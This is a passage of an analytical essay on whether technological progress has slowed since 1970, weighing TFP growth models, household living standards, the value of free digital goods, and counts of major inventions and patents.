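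His second test is fairer because it lets both models revise their trend every year as new data arrive. For the United States since 1890, the exponential model's typical error is about 25% larger than the linear model's ten years ahead and about 40% larger twenty years ahead. The exponential model also does worse in each of the other 22 countries. A straight line fits the data well even for Taiwan, one of the fastest-growing economies in the world.

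In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) formally compare the exponential and additive models. They start by giving the exponential model a 90% probability, then update it according to how well each model predicts American TFP ten years ahead. The evidence is inconclusive until the 1960s, but by 2022 nearly all the probability has moved to the additive model. The additive model still does better when they allow the exponential model two abrupt changes in its growth rate and the additive model only one change in its yearly gain.

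They also find that professional forecasts of productivity fit the additive model better. This is weak evidence, because the two models give similar ten-year predictions at recent growth rates. At 1% a year, productivity rises 10.5% over a decade if growth compounds and 10% if it doesn't. Forecasters may also just be extrapolating the slow growth they have seen.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises a critique from LessWrong. According to the critique, exponential curves fit better over longer periods, and a straight line fits recent data well more because of assumptions about random noise than because of growth itself.

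The worry about noise is reasonable, because yearly percentage changes in American TFP were about three times as variable before the Second World War as after it, while changes in points were about equally variable. A model that assumes noise of constant size in points could therefore score well for reasons unrelated to the trend. But when Jones and colleagues ignored the noise and compared only the central forecasts, the additive model's average squared error was less than half that of the alternative. The additive model also performed better when they let the size of the noise change over time.

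The objection about longer periods is harder to answer. If Philippon's line for 1890 to the early 1930s is extended backwards, it reaches a TFP of zero in about 1831. He accepts that no single line fits the whole record. The later study sets TFP in 1890 at 1 and estimates that the yearly gain was about 0.02 until the 1930s and 0.07 by 1950. Using British income per person as a rough substitute for earlier TFP, Philippon finds similar increases in the yearly gain around 1650 and 1830.

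He accounts for these jumps with a model in which growth is additive within an era, but each year has a 0.5–1% chance of starting a new era with a different yearly gain. The new gain depends on the level TFP has already reached. He associates new eras with general purpose technologies, such as electricity, that improve many other technologies at once. So the additive model describes the decades since the 1930s well, but it doesn't rule out another jump.

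Part of the disagreement is about how much one improvement helps with the next. Philippon asks what would have happened if the TFP boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, TFP would now be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high, which he finds hard to believe. Under additive growth, TFP would be about 10% higher and output per hour about 15% higher.

He also thinks people misuse the example of the microscope. A better microscope may lead to new medicines, but growth is exponential only if those medicines help people build better microscopes. He finds such feedback loops almost impossible to imagine in service industries "short of a true AI revolution".

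Whether "slowdown" is the right word also depends on whether TFP includes the gains from better schooling. Philippon's preferred series includes them. When he uses Fernald's series, which excludes them, the yearly gains in points drift downwards, though not by a statistically significant amount. Gordon's estimates, which also exclude them, show a large drop in these yearly gains. Since the education adjustment seems well founded, the additive model probably explains much of the slowdown but not all of it. The model doesn't support Kurzweil either, since equal yearly gains would add as much to TFP in the second forty years as in the first.

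### Why growth slowed

Gordon's explanation is that the great inventions were unusually important and arrived close together. He groups them into four clusters: electricity; the internal combustion engine and what followed from it, such as motorways and supermarkets; chemicals and pharmaceuticals; and entertainment, communication and information. He argues that advances since 1970 have mostly been in the last cluster, while progress in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions has slowed.

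He doesn't calculate how much of the earlier growth came from the four clusters, but Bakker and colleagues do. They multiply each industry's TFP growth by its share of the economy, then add up the results for the industries in the clusters. The total is 38% of American TFP growth in 1899–1941. More than a third of that comes from wholesale and retail trade, which benefited from trucks and cars but was not itself a new technology. Without trade, the share is 21%.

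New factory equipment is also estimated to have raised TFP beyond the direct contribution of these industries. Adding these spillovers raises the share to 50% in the 1920s and 56% in 1929–41. Electricity alone accounts for only about 14% in the 1920s, when its effect should have been greatest. Trade, railways and farming contributed most over the whole period.

This is good evidence that a handful of inventions did not produce most of the growth before 1941. It is weaker evidence against Gordon's account of the following decades, which the data don't cover. The four clusters' share of growth, not counting spillovers, rose from 29% in 1899–1909 to 45% in 1929–41, and it could have risen further in the 1950s and 1960s.

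Bakker and colleagues also compare the great inventions with computing. In 1974–2012, the industries that produced information and communication technology contributed 0.43 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which is 54% of the total and nearly as much as the 0.49 points from the great inventions in 1899–1941. Most of the slowdown between the two periods came from the rest of the economy, whose contribution fell from about 0.80 points a year to 0.36. The two calculations cover slightly different parts of the economy, but this fall is large.

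One reason productivity growth slowed could be the growth of services, which now make up about 80% of the economy. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whose views Gordon summarises, points out that many service jobs involve cooking, serving food or cleaning, and have changed little in centuries. He calculates that industries producing less than 5% of output do more than 80% of corporate research and development. This can explain why progress in computing did little for the average workplace, but not why services improved faster before the war, when trade was the largest single contributor to TFP growth.

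Bakker and colleagues credit the earlier growth to an educated workforce, strong competition and American firms' readiness to close inefficient plants and replace old machines. If they are right, growth could have slowed because these conditions weakened, even if inventors were as productive as ever.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms now obtain more patents for each unit of research effort, and that firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster productivity growth. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. The study covers only about the last four decades, so it may help explain why growth stayed low, but not why it first fell.

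Gordon also lists several "headwinds", including rising inequality, an ageing population, public debt and slower gains in education. These matter for his forecast of living standards, but they don't explain the fall in TFP growth. Inequality changes who receives the gains, ageing reduces the hours people work, and his TFP figures already exclude the contribution of education.

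## Changes in daily life in 1930–1970 and 1970–2010

Productivity statistics mostly measure what people produce for sale, so they can miss changes in how people live. A more direct test is to compare an ordinary American household in 1930, 1970 and 2010 and see which forty-year period changed it more. The table gives rounded figures from US censuses and other national statistics, except for the 1930 refrigerator and car figures, which are historians' estimates. The first plumbing figure is for 1940, the first year the census included plumbing.

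| | 1930 | 1970 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with electricity | 68% | nearly all | nearly all |
| Homes with complete indoor plumbing | 55% (1940) | 93% | 99% |
| Homes with a mechanical refrigerator | 8% | nearly all | nearly all |
| Households with a telephone | 41% | 90% | 97% |
| Households with a car | 60% | 82% | 91% |
| Homes with a television | none | 95% | nearly all |
| Homes with air conditioning | almost none | 36% | 87% |
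| Households with a computer | none | none | 77% |
| Households with internet access | none | none | 71% |
| Airline trips per 100 people per year | under 1 | about 80 | about 230 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 59.7 | 70.8 | 78.7 |

Most rows show a larger change in the earlier period, partly because a share can't exceed 100%. Once nearly every home has a refrigerator, better refrigerators can't raise the share much further. The last two rows have no such ceiling. Life expectancy rose by 11.1 years in the first period and 7.9 in the second. Airline trips rose by a far larger percentage before 1970, but the number of trips per person rose more after 1970.

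### The case for the earlier period

Robert Gordon argues that many of the great improvements could happen only once, such as getting running water at home instead of carrying it from a well, or speeding up travel from the horse to the jet. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he asked readers to choose between two packages. The first had running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002. The second had everything invented since, including Facebook and the iPad, but no running water or indoor toilets. He expected almost everyone to pick the first. They probably would, but the choice compares plumbing, which took generations to reach most homes, with a single decade of electronics.

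Tyler Cowen made a related case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had grown quickly by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, the big technologies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and many bright children who had not yet been educated. His main measure was median family income, which grew much more slowly after 1973. He thought the internet had brought people real enjoyment and knowledge but little income, because so much of it is free and it employs few people.

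In *You Call this Progress?*, a 2015 post on his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy argues that daily life changed more between 1885 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2015. He imagines one person sleeping through each period. The first wakes to cars, aircraft, radio, television and atomic bombs. The second wakes to mobile phones, which look like telephones without a cord, and computers, which look like interactive televisions. Of Murphy's examples, only satellite navigation would seem like magic to the second sleeper. Murphy, who was born in 1970, also makes the "slightly overstated" claim that no major new invention has come into use in his lifetime, whereas the 45 years before it were full of them.

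Phil, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, came to a similar view in 2014 after reading a 1969 Elmore Leonard novel that he had assumed was from the 1990s or later. Apart from the prices, he found little in it that showed its age. He notes that in 1910 the United States had 8 telephones per 100 people, and 30% of workers were farmers. By 1960 most people lived in cities, with indoor plumbing, a telephone and a television. The geographer Dorling (2020) points out in *The Pace of Change* that the Boeing 747 is more than half a century old.

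### Which start date, and whose household

These comparisons start too early to settle the question about 1930–1970. Murphy's first sleeper is asleep when the car, the aeroplane and radio arrive, but Americans already had all three by 1930. Phil's fifty years begin before most people had ridden in a car.

Murphy also classes computers, mobile phones and satellite navigation as refinements, because earlier versions existed before 1970. By that rule, much of the change between 1930 and 1970 was refinement too. Refrigerators and electric ranges were on sale in 1930, and inventors had already demonstrated television. The change over the next forty years was mostly that ordinary families got them. If we count adoption for the earlier period, we should also count it for the later one, when the share of households with internet access rose from zero to 71%.

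The choice of household matters at least as much. In 1930 about 85% of homes in towns and cities had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms. Daily life for a farm family therefore changed enormously by 1970, while a prosperous city family might already have had electric light, a bathroom, a telephone and a car in 1930. One commenter on Murphy's post described the change since his parents' generation as the "democratisation of stuff" that only the rich had owned in the 1930s and 1940s. Another replied that this was an American perspective. In China, most families got their first refrigerator, television and telephone after 1970, so the same comparison there would show more change in the later period.

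Gains in life expectancy also varied by age. A commenter on Phil's post found in American life tables slow, steady gains for 40-year-olds both before and after 1960, but no progress for 80-year-olds between 1910 and 1960 and large gains afterwards. Much of the earlier rise in life expectancy at birth came from fewer infant deaths. Another commenter cited official figures showing that about 10% of babies died in their first year in 1915, 3% in 1960 and 0.5% recently.

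The list of goods is also biased towards large physical objects. Finding a fact, getting directions or talking to a relative abroad changed more after 1970 than cooking or washing did. Phil conceded that he could not show whether wireless internet access matters more or less than the first telephone. Household changes still seem to have improved the average American's physical comfort more in 1930–1970 than in 1970–2010, but by a smaller margin than the stories about sleepers and grandparents suggest.

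### How fast new goods spread

People who think change is accelerating often point out that new technologies now spread faster. The best-known evidence is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimate that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

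Their lag is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not to its adoption in most homes there. Much of the shortening could therefore come from poorer countries getting new technology sooner, so it is weak evidence about American households.

Within the United States, the evidence on whether households adopt new technology faster than they used to is mixed. In 1930 the telephone was more than fifty years old and had reached only 41% of households, whereas the internet went from a rarity to a majority of homes in well under twenty years. But *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, an article from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gives older examples that were just as quick. Radio went from 10% of households in 1925 to 68% a decade later, and television reached half of homes within eight years of going on sale. The article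 also lists recent products that are in far fewer than half of homes, including home robots (introduced in 2002) and consumer 3D printers (2010), but this is weak evidence because every period has products that fail.

A better point in the article is that income distorts these comparisons of adoption speeds. When the telephone was new, most families had little money to spare, so even a very useful device would have spread slowly. Today even poor households can usually afford some new gadgets. Faster adoption may therefore reflect richer buyers rather than faster technological progress.

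Shorter lags also can't keep raising the pace of change by themselves. Suppose inventors produce ten important household goods per decade and the lag before families get them falls from 45 years to 25. During the transition, families receive an extra twenty years' worth of goods. Once the lag stops falling, they again receive ten per decade.

### What free digital goods are worth

Economists can value things that families use constantly but don't pay for, such as search engines, by estimating consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay for something minus the price they actually pay. Someone who would pay $50 for a book and gets it for $30 has a surplus of $20. GDP includes the $30. If the book were free, GDP would include nothing and the surplus would be the whole $50. Paid services also generate surplus. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that eBay's buyers gained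 a median of $4 per transaction in 2003, or $7 billion in total.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers measured the surplus from digital goods in large online experiments, published in 2019. They asked people whether they would give up a service for a set period in return for varying sums of money. According to MIT Sloan, the median user would need $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. Cowen's summary of an earlier version, *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), gives about $1,100 a year for video streaming and $40 to $50 a month for Facebook.

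Cowen found the figure for search hard to believe, and there are good reasons to be wary of these estimates. Those for search, email and maps add up to about $29,600 a year, roughly 70% of the average American's disposable income in 2015. The experiments measured how much money people would accept to give up a service, rather than how much they would pay for it, so income didn't limit their answers. The researchers made some participants give up Facebook, but most of the answers came from surveys.

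Later work by some of the same researchers supports the ranking more than the dollar amounts. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a study, done with Facebook's owner Meta, in which people valued Google Search more than meeting friends in person. The dollar amounts can also depend heavily on which average is used. For AI chatbots, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, found a mean value of $124.50 a month and a median of $11.40.

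Nobody ran these experiments in 1930 or 1970. People today would presumably also ask for enormous sums to live without electricity or running water for a year. The survey values are good evidence that GDP misses a lot, but they can't show that it misses more than it used to.

### How large the missing gains would have to be

Some economists think that unmeasured gains of this kind explain why productivity growth seemed to fall again after 2004. Syverson calculates how large those gains would have to be in his 2016 working paper, *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (revised and published in 2017). American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3% a year in 2005–15. Using a broader measure that covers the whole economy, he estimates that without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or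 $8,400 per person. In slides from later in 2016, he raised this to about $3 trillion, or $9,200 per person.

He then compares the gap with existing estimates of the surplus from the internet, most of which are below $150 billion a year. The largest estimate comes from a method that includes the value of the time people spend online. He adds the value of leisure, about $86,300 a year per person, to disposable income of $42,100, and takes 3% of the total, about $3,850, as each person's surplus from the internet. About 220 million more people had broadband at home in 2015 than in 2004, so the extra surplus is about $842 billion, less than a third of the gap.

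This argument is weaker now than when Syverson made it, because later choice experiments produced much larger values. Google Maps and Facebook appeared around or after 2004, and streaming spread after that. The survey values for maps, streaming and Facebook add up to roughly $5,300 a year for someone who uses all three, well over half of $8,400. Search and email are worth more, but they were already popular by 2004. Counting them would raise growth in 1995–2004 as well, and could make the later slowdown look worse.

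His comparison across countries doesn't depend on the value of any service. Productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data. If unmeasured digital goods explained the fall, growth should have fallen most where people used them most. But the size of the fall was unrelated to the share of households with broadband or the share of the economy that produces information technology. Cowen found this persuasive. In Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016), he asked whether undervalued technology could explain much of the slowdown and answered "not really".

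Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, calculate that American businesses would have produced $3 trillion (24%) more in 2015 if output per hour had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. They don't dispute that the statistics miss a lot, but ask whether the statistics miss more than before. For example, official price indexes understate how quickly computers and communications equipment improve, but American production of this equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. Correcting for the understated improvement, and for software and other intangible investment, makes the slowdown larger, because it adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1995–2004 and only 0.2 points in 2004–14.

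Byrne and colleagues put the gains from free digital services at about 0.3 points a year, compared with a slowdown of about 1.8 points. They also think that adding these gains to productivity would be a mistake. Someone who watches videos online combines a purchased good with their own free time, much as a parent does when playing football with a child. The parent's enjoyment is real, but it doesn't mean businesses have become more efficient. This is a sound reason to keep such gains out of productivity statistics, but a comparison of daily life should still include them. Byrne and colleagues accept that market productivity may have become a less reliable guide to welfare.

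### What the statistics missed before 1970

Both studies concern the slowdown after 2004. Free online services can't explain why growth fell in the 1970s, because hardly anyone used them before the 1990s, but their value could still have offset the accumulated shortfall by 2010. At Gordon's rates, output per hour in 2010 would have been about 60% higher if it had kept growing as fast as in 1920–70. With the same hours of work, that would be roughly an extra $29,000 a year for each American. The survey values for search, email and maps add up to about the same amount. If the surveys are accurate, these three services could offset the whole shortfall for a person who uses all of them, provided that the statistics missed nothing comparable before 1970.

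GDP figures for 1930–1970 also missed comparable gains. Radio and television broadcasts were free to anyone with a set, so most of their value was consumer surplus. Washing machines and other appliances saved hours of unpaid housework, which GDP doesn't count. Antibiotics and vaccines cost little compared with the value of the lives they saved.

Health is probably the largest omission. In *The Health of Nations* (2002), William Nordhaus estimated that longer lives were worth about as much to Americans over the twentieth century as all the measured growth in their other consumption. Life expectancy rose more in 1930–1970 than in 1970–2010, but the comparison in dollars is less clear because richer people will pay more for an extra year. In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel valued the gains from 1970 to 2000 at about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly half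 of average GDP in those decades.

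## Counts of major inventions

Productivity and living standards show the effects of technology, often decades after its invention. To measure invention itself, researchers list important inventions, date each one and count how many fall in each period. The counts depend on which inventions researchers consider important and how they date them. Television, for example, could be dated to its first public demonstrations in the 1920s or its first regular broadcasts in the 1930s.

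### Lists that peak in the 1930s

Field cited lists by Jacob Schmookler (1966), Gerhard Mensch (1979) and Alfred Kleinknecht (1987) when he argued that the 1930s were unusually inventive. Kleinknecht's list runs from 1850 to 1969 and has four categories: products, processes, instruments and other innovations. The total and two of the categories peak in the 1930s, and the peak for products is especially marked. Schmookler counted both basic innovations and improvements, and his numbers peak in the second half of the decade. Mensch's chronology has a similar peak.

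These lists became evidence in a debate about the economist Joseph Schumpeter's theory that innovations arrive in clusters and that the clusters drive long waves of growth. A peak in a list isn't enough to show this, because random events also bunch together. Suppose major inventions arrive independently at an average rate of ten per decade. The count per decade will then follow a Poisson distribution and fall between 4 and 16 in about 19 decades out of 20. Over twelve decades, the length of Kleinknecht's list, the highest count will be at least 15 about two times in three, so a peak 50% above the average could easily be luck.

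In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) combined earlier lists into a new series and tested several precise definitions of clustering against a random (Poisson) process. The data supported only the weakest definition, overdispersion, meaning that the counts vary more than such a process would predict. The rate of major inventions therefore probably varied, but this doesn't establish that the 1930s were a true cluster. Overdispersion could also arise if the people who made the lists knew some decades better than others.

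Another test seems to favour Schumpeter more. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted a Poisson model with repeating cycles to yearly counts for 1764–1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. But that period covers only three and a half of the longest cycles, and a model with five cycles can fit many chance fluctuations.

The bigger problem for comparing 1930–1970 with 1970–2010 is that the lists end too early. Kleinknecht's stops in 1969, and Schmookler's book came out in 1966. These lists can support a claim that the 1930s were more inventive than the decades on either side, but not one about the decades after 1970.

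### Huebner's declining rate

The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873 and was falling rapidly. He calculated this rate by dividing the number of innovations each year by the world's population. His source was *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that runs into the twenty-first century. It lists 8,583 events, of which he used the 7,198 since the Dark Ages.

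Huebner wanted to distinguish between two models. If technology has no limit, he reasoned, each invention gives people more to build on, so the rate per person should rise exponentially. If technology has an economic limit, beyond which further inventions are possible but not worth the cost, the rate should follow a bell curve, peaking halfway to the limit and then falling towards zero. He adjusted the bell curve for population growth by assuming that a larger population makes it taller and narrower:

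$$r = k_1 P^{k_2} \exp\left\{-k_3\left[P^{k_2}(t-\mu)\right]^2\right\}$$

Here $r$ is the number of events per year per billion people, $P$ is the population in billions and $t$ is the year. Fitting the curve to yearly data for 1453–2003 gave $k_1 = 15.11$, $k_2 = 0.3078$, $k_3 = 0.00001732$ and $\mu = 1832$. The curve peaks later than 1832 because the population was growing.

The 1873 peak is imprecise, because the fitted curve is almost flat from 1850 to 1900 and the highest decade in the data centres on 1845. The decline in the twentieth century is much clearer. Huebner predicted that in 2024 the rate would fall below the Dark Ages' highest rate of three events per year per billion people.

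He also used the curve to estimate how much technology remains to be invented. Multiplying $r$ by $P$ gives the number of events per year, and adding these up over all time gives the limit on the total number of events. On this calculation, the world had reached 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

Putting historical population estimates into Huebner's formula shows how much of the decline comes from dividing by population.

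| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1930 | 2.1 | 14.6 | 30 |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 40 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

The number of events per year keeps rising until about 1980, more than a century after the rate per person peaks. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. The comparison with the Dark Ages is also misleading because the world's population was then only about 0.3 billion. Three events per billion people was roughly one event a year, whereas the same rate in 2024 gives more than twenty.

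The fitted curve gives about 1,400 events for 1930–1970 and about 1,500 for 1970–2010, or 1.1 times as many. The count did not decline, but the increase is far smaller than the sixteenfold one implied by Kurzweil's claim of doubling every decade, or the fivefold one implied by the lenient version.

### Choosing a denominator

The number of major inventions can rise while the number per person or per researcher falls. This would happen if the world produced 20 major inventions in one decade and 40 in a later one, while the population tripled and the number of researchers rose tenfold.

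| | Earlier decade | Later decade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 20 | 40 | Doubles |
| Population (billions) | 2 | 6 | Triples |
| Researchers | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Rises tenfold |
| Inventions per billion people | 10 | 6.7 | Falls by a third |
| Inventions per 100,000 researchers | 20 | 4 | Falls by 80% |

The plain count of inventions is the right measure of how fast technology is changing, because people can benefit from inventions wherever they come from. Testing whether invention is getting harder requires dividing that count by the effort that goes into it, such as the number of researchers. Dividing by world population doesn't answer either question well, since much of the population growth took place in countries where few people had the education or money to do research.

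Huebner accepted that this was a potential problem and offered a second series that avoids it, the number of American patents granted to US residents divided by the US population. This rate peaked in 1916 and was lower at the end of the century. He also argued that dividing by world population was conservative, because dividing by income would produce an even steeper fall. World income per person rose by a factor of 9.6 between 1900 and 2000, while population rose by a factor of 3.8. But people are richer partly because of earlier inventions, so dividing by income would count useful inventions against later inventors. Education spending is a more reasonable denominator because it is closer to an input. American education spending per person rose sixfold after inflation between 1949–50 and 2001–02.

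A falling rate per person also doesn't imply that technology is approaching a limit. If inventors produced 36 major inventions a year forever while the population grew, the rate per person would fall steadily, but the total number of inventions would grow without end. Huebner compared a bell curve with exponential growth and didn't consider cases like this one. The bell curve fits better, but the area under it is finite, so his method would have produced a limit whether or not one exists.

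### Replies to Huebner

Some critics attacked the patent series. Bailey (2005) reported in *Creative Accounting* that American patents per person had halved by 1985 but were back to 75% of their peak by 1999. John Smart, a futurist who reviewed Huebner's paper for the website Acceleration Watch, used different patent office tables and found that the rate had returned to 95% of its 1914 peak. stbalbach (2005) quotes this part of the review in a thread on the forum MetaFilter.

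The recovery in patents is a serious problem for Huebner's use of them as additional evidence for a bell curve, because a bell curve does not turn upwards again. His own graph shows an upswing in the 1990s, which he mentioned but didn't explain. The rise in patents is weaker evidence that invention itself recovered. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent laws changed a lot over the period, so a patent in 1999 may not represent the same amount of invention as one in 1916.

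Smart nevertheless took the possibility of a decline seriously. He suggested that human-led innovation naturally levels off as people get richer and meet their basic needs. People with enough housing and transport pursue innovations in entertainment, status and social life, which are harder to count. This could explain a decline in listed inventions even if technology is not approaching a limit, but it would be hard to test with a list that omits such innovations.

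The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis also replied, in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005). He considers the idea that people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the rate of innovation per person could fall even if each inventor stayed as productive as before.

Other objections concerned the list itself. In *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a New Scientist article, one critic called the events arbitrary and said they had "no basis as a measure of innovation". Huebner argues in the paper that a subjective list is still useful if its editors apply the same standard throughout. That is right in principle, but he also notes that Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, which suggests they didn't apply the same standard throughout.

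Huebner thought the minor improvements listed for recent decades strengthened his case, because removing them would lower the recent rate and make the decline steeper. That would follow if only recent decades included such entries, but the editors may also have listed minor improvements from the nineteenth century or missed important recent work. It isn't possible to tell how the decline would change without going through the list again with one standard.

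Huebner suggested that the cause might be the limits of the human brain, though he did not rule out an economic limit. He named AI among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil used lists of major events to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted milestones from the history of life and technology on two logarithmic axes, the time since each event and the time until the next one. The events fall roughly along a straight line, and the gaps between them shrink from hundreds of millions of years in the distant past to decades near the present.

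Much of the data came from Modis (2002), *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. Modis collected thirteen sets of milestones, spanning the big bang to the present, from various scientific sources. He grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones, most of which are clusters of several events (Modis 2024, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*).

The main objection to Kurzweil's chart is that people list recent events at closer intervals than distant ones. Suppose an author picks one event from ten years ago, one from a hundred, one from a thousand, and so on. Each gap is nine tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on the chart. An author in 1500 with the same habit would have drawn the same line, and change would have appeared to speed up until 1500.

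Using thirteen lists makes the chart less dependent on one person's taste, but it doesn't remove a bias common to all of them. The long-run pattern is probably at least partly real, since people clearly invented more in the past ten thousand years than in the ten thousand before. The chart is much less informative about the twentieth century, because a list of 28 milestones for the whole history of the universe has room for only a few events between 1930 and 2010. Moving or removing one of them could change whether the pace appears to rise or fall.

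### Modis's forecasts from similar data

Modis used the milestones to forecast a slowdown. He assumed that all of them are equally important, and that importance is the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity of milestone $i$ is therefore:

$$C_i = \frac{I}{t_{i+1}-t_i}$$

where $I$ is the common level of importance and $t_i$ is the date of the milestone. If the next milestone comes after 50 years instead of 100, the complexity doubles. "Complexity" in this sense contains no information beyond the gaps between events, so any bias in the choice of events carries over into it.

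He then fitted two curves to these values: an exponential, as Kurzweil's view would suggest, and a logistic, which starts out similarly but levels off at a ceiling. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because a logistic curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it first resembled. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise says that Modis's data could be the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity. Modis chose the logistic curve because of the quality of the fit and what he called common sense. That curve implied that complexity was already growing at its maximum rate in 2002.

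Twenty years later, Modis compared the two forecasts with events. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he thought none had appeared. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts AI as the latest of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, comparable in importance to the internet, and expects the next around 2050–2052. This is a different set of milestones from the 28, so the forecasts aren't directly comparable. But if AI counts as a milestone, it came earlier than the logistic forecast of 2033. Someone who dated it to the advances in machine learning of the 2010s could even claim it as one of the missing milestones that the exponential curve predicted. Whether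 the exponential forecast failed therefore depends on a judgement about when AI became important enough to count.

The claim that complexity has peaked has a similar problem. Modis can't calculate the complexity of the AI milestone until he knows the date of the next one, so the value that would best test his forecast isn't available yet. Modis (2026) still expects the growth of technological novelty to slow soon. He notes that his curve resembles the rise and fall of world population growth, which would make sense if more people produce more innovations.

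### What a list can show

Lists compiled soon after the events can overcount or undercount them. Editors include minor events that later editors will drop, such as the shuttle missions, but they also miss events whose importance is not yet clear. ARPANET, the computer network that developed into the internet, began operating in 1969. An editor in 1975 could reasonably have left it out, but few would now. Mensch published his list in 1979, so part of its decline after the 1930s could reflect the delay in recognizing important inventions.

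The length of a book also limits how many events it can include. If inventors had become sixteen times as productive, Bunch and Hellemans would probably have raised their standard for including an event. They would not have made their later chapters sixteen times as long. A fairly flat count could therefore hide a large increase, and dividing it by a growing population would always produce a decline. This makes Huebner's study weak evidence against Kurzweil, even though its numbers fall far short of his claim.

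Agreement between lists only slightly strengthens the case for Huebner's results. The Adam Smith Institute reports that Michael Woodley compared Huebner's figures with data from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and found a correlation of 0.865. This suggests that Huebner's results don't depend on the tastes of two editors. But Murray's data stop in 1950, so they can't confirm the decline in the later twentieth century, when Huebner's fitted rate falls fastest. Historians may also agree because they rely on the same earlier histories.

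A better test would compare lists compiled at different times. If lists from 1950 and 2000 both peaked about thirty years before publication, the peak would probably reflect how long people take to recognise an invention. If both peaked in the 1930s, the peak would probably be real. The existing evidence for a 1930s peak is suggestive, because three lists agree and the later two authors had at least three decades of hindsight. The evidence about what happened after 1970 is much weaker.

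Even a perfect list would leave out the gradual improvements that make an invention useful. It would count the first transistor as one event and omit the decades of work that made transistors cheap enough to put millions of them in a home computer. Tyler Cowen wrote that an average person could more easily produce an important innovation in the nineteenth century, which is close to Huebner's claim. A reviewer at Econlib (2011) replied that innovation isn't driven by "aha!" moments.

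Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, told New Scientist that he would rather track capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He noted that only some of these had followed exponential trends. Tracking capabilities avoids having to decide which inventions matter, and it includes gradual improvements. But it still requires choosing which capabilities to track, and a chart of travel speeds would omit the telephone, which made many journeys unnecessary.

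## Patents and papers measured by text and citation

Hand-made lists of inventions depend on what their editors thought worth including, while a computer can apply one rule to millions of documents. The two main ways of doing this seem to give conflicting results. The wording of American patents suggests a wave of breakthroughs that began around 1985, while citations suggest that papers and patents became much less disruptive over roughly the same decades.

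### Breakthroughs in the wording of patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2020; journal version 2021), Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues analysed the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that an important patent differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

Researchers used text to measure patents because citations are a poor guide to early ones. The patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by March 2018. A 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing, whose inventor was five years old, had eleven by June 2018.

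The calculation starts by giving each word or phrase in a patent a weight, which is higher if the patent uses it often and few earlier patents used it:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{uses of the term in the patent}}{\text{all terms in the patent}} \times \log\frac{N}{1+N_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier patents and $N_w$ is the number that contain the term. If an inventor writes "alternating current" when only three of 400,000 earlier patents contain the phrase, the logarithm is 11.5, compared with 0.7 for a word that appears in half of them.

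The formula counts only earlier patents, which matters for phrases that later became common. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of later patents also used. Counting patents from all years would make the phrase look common and hide what was new about the motor.

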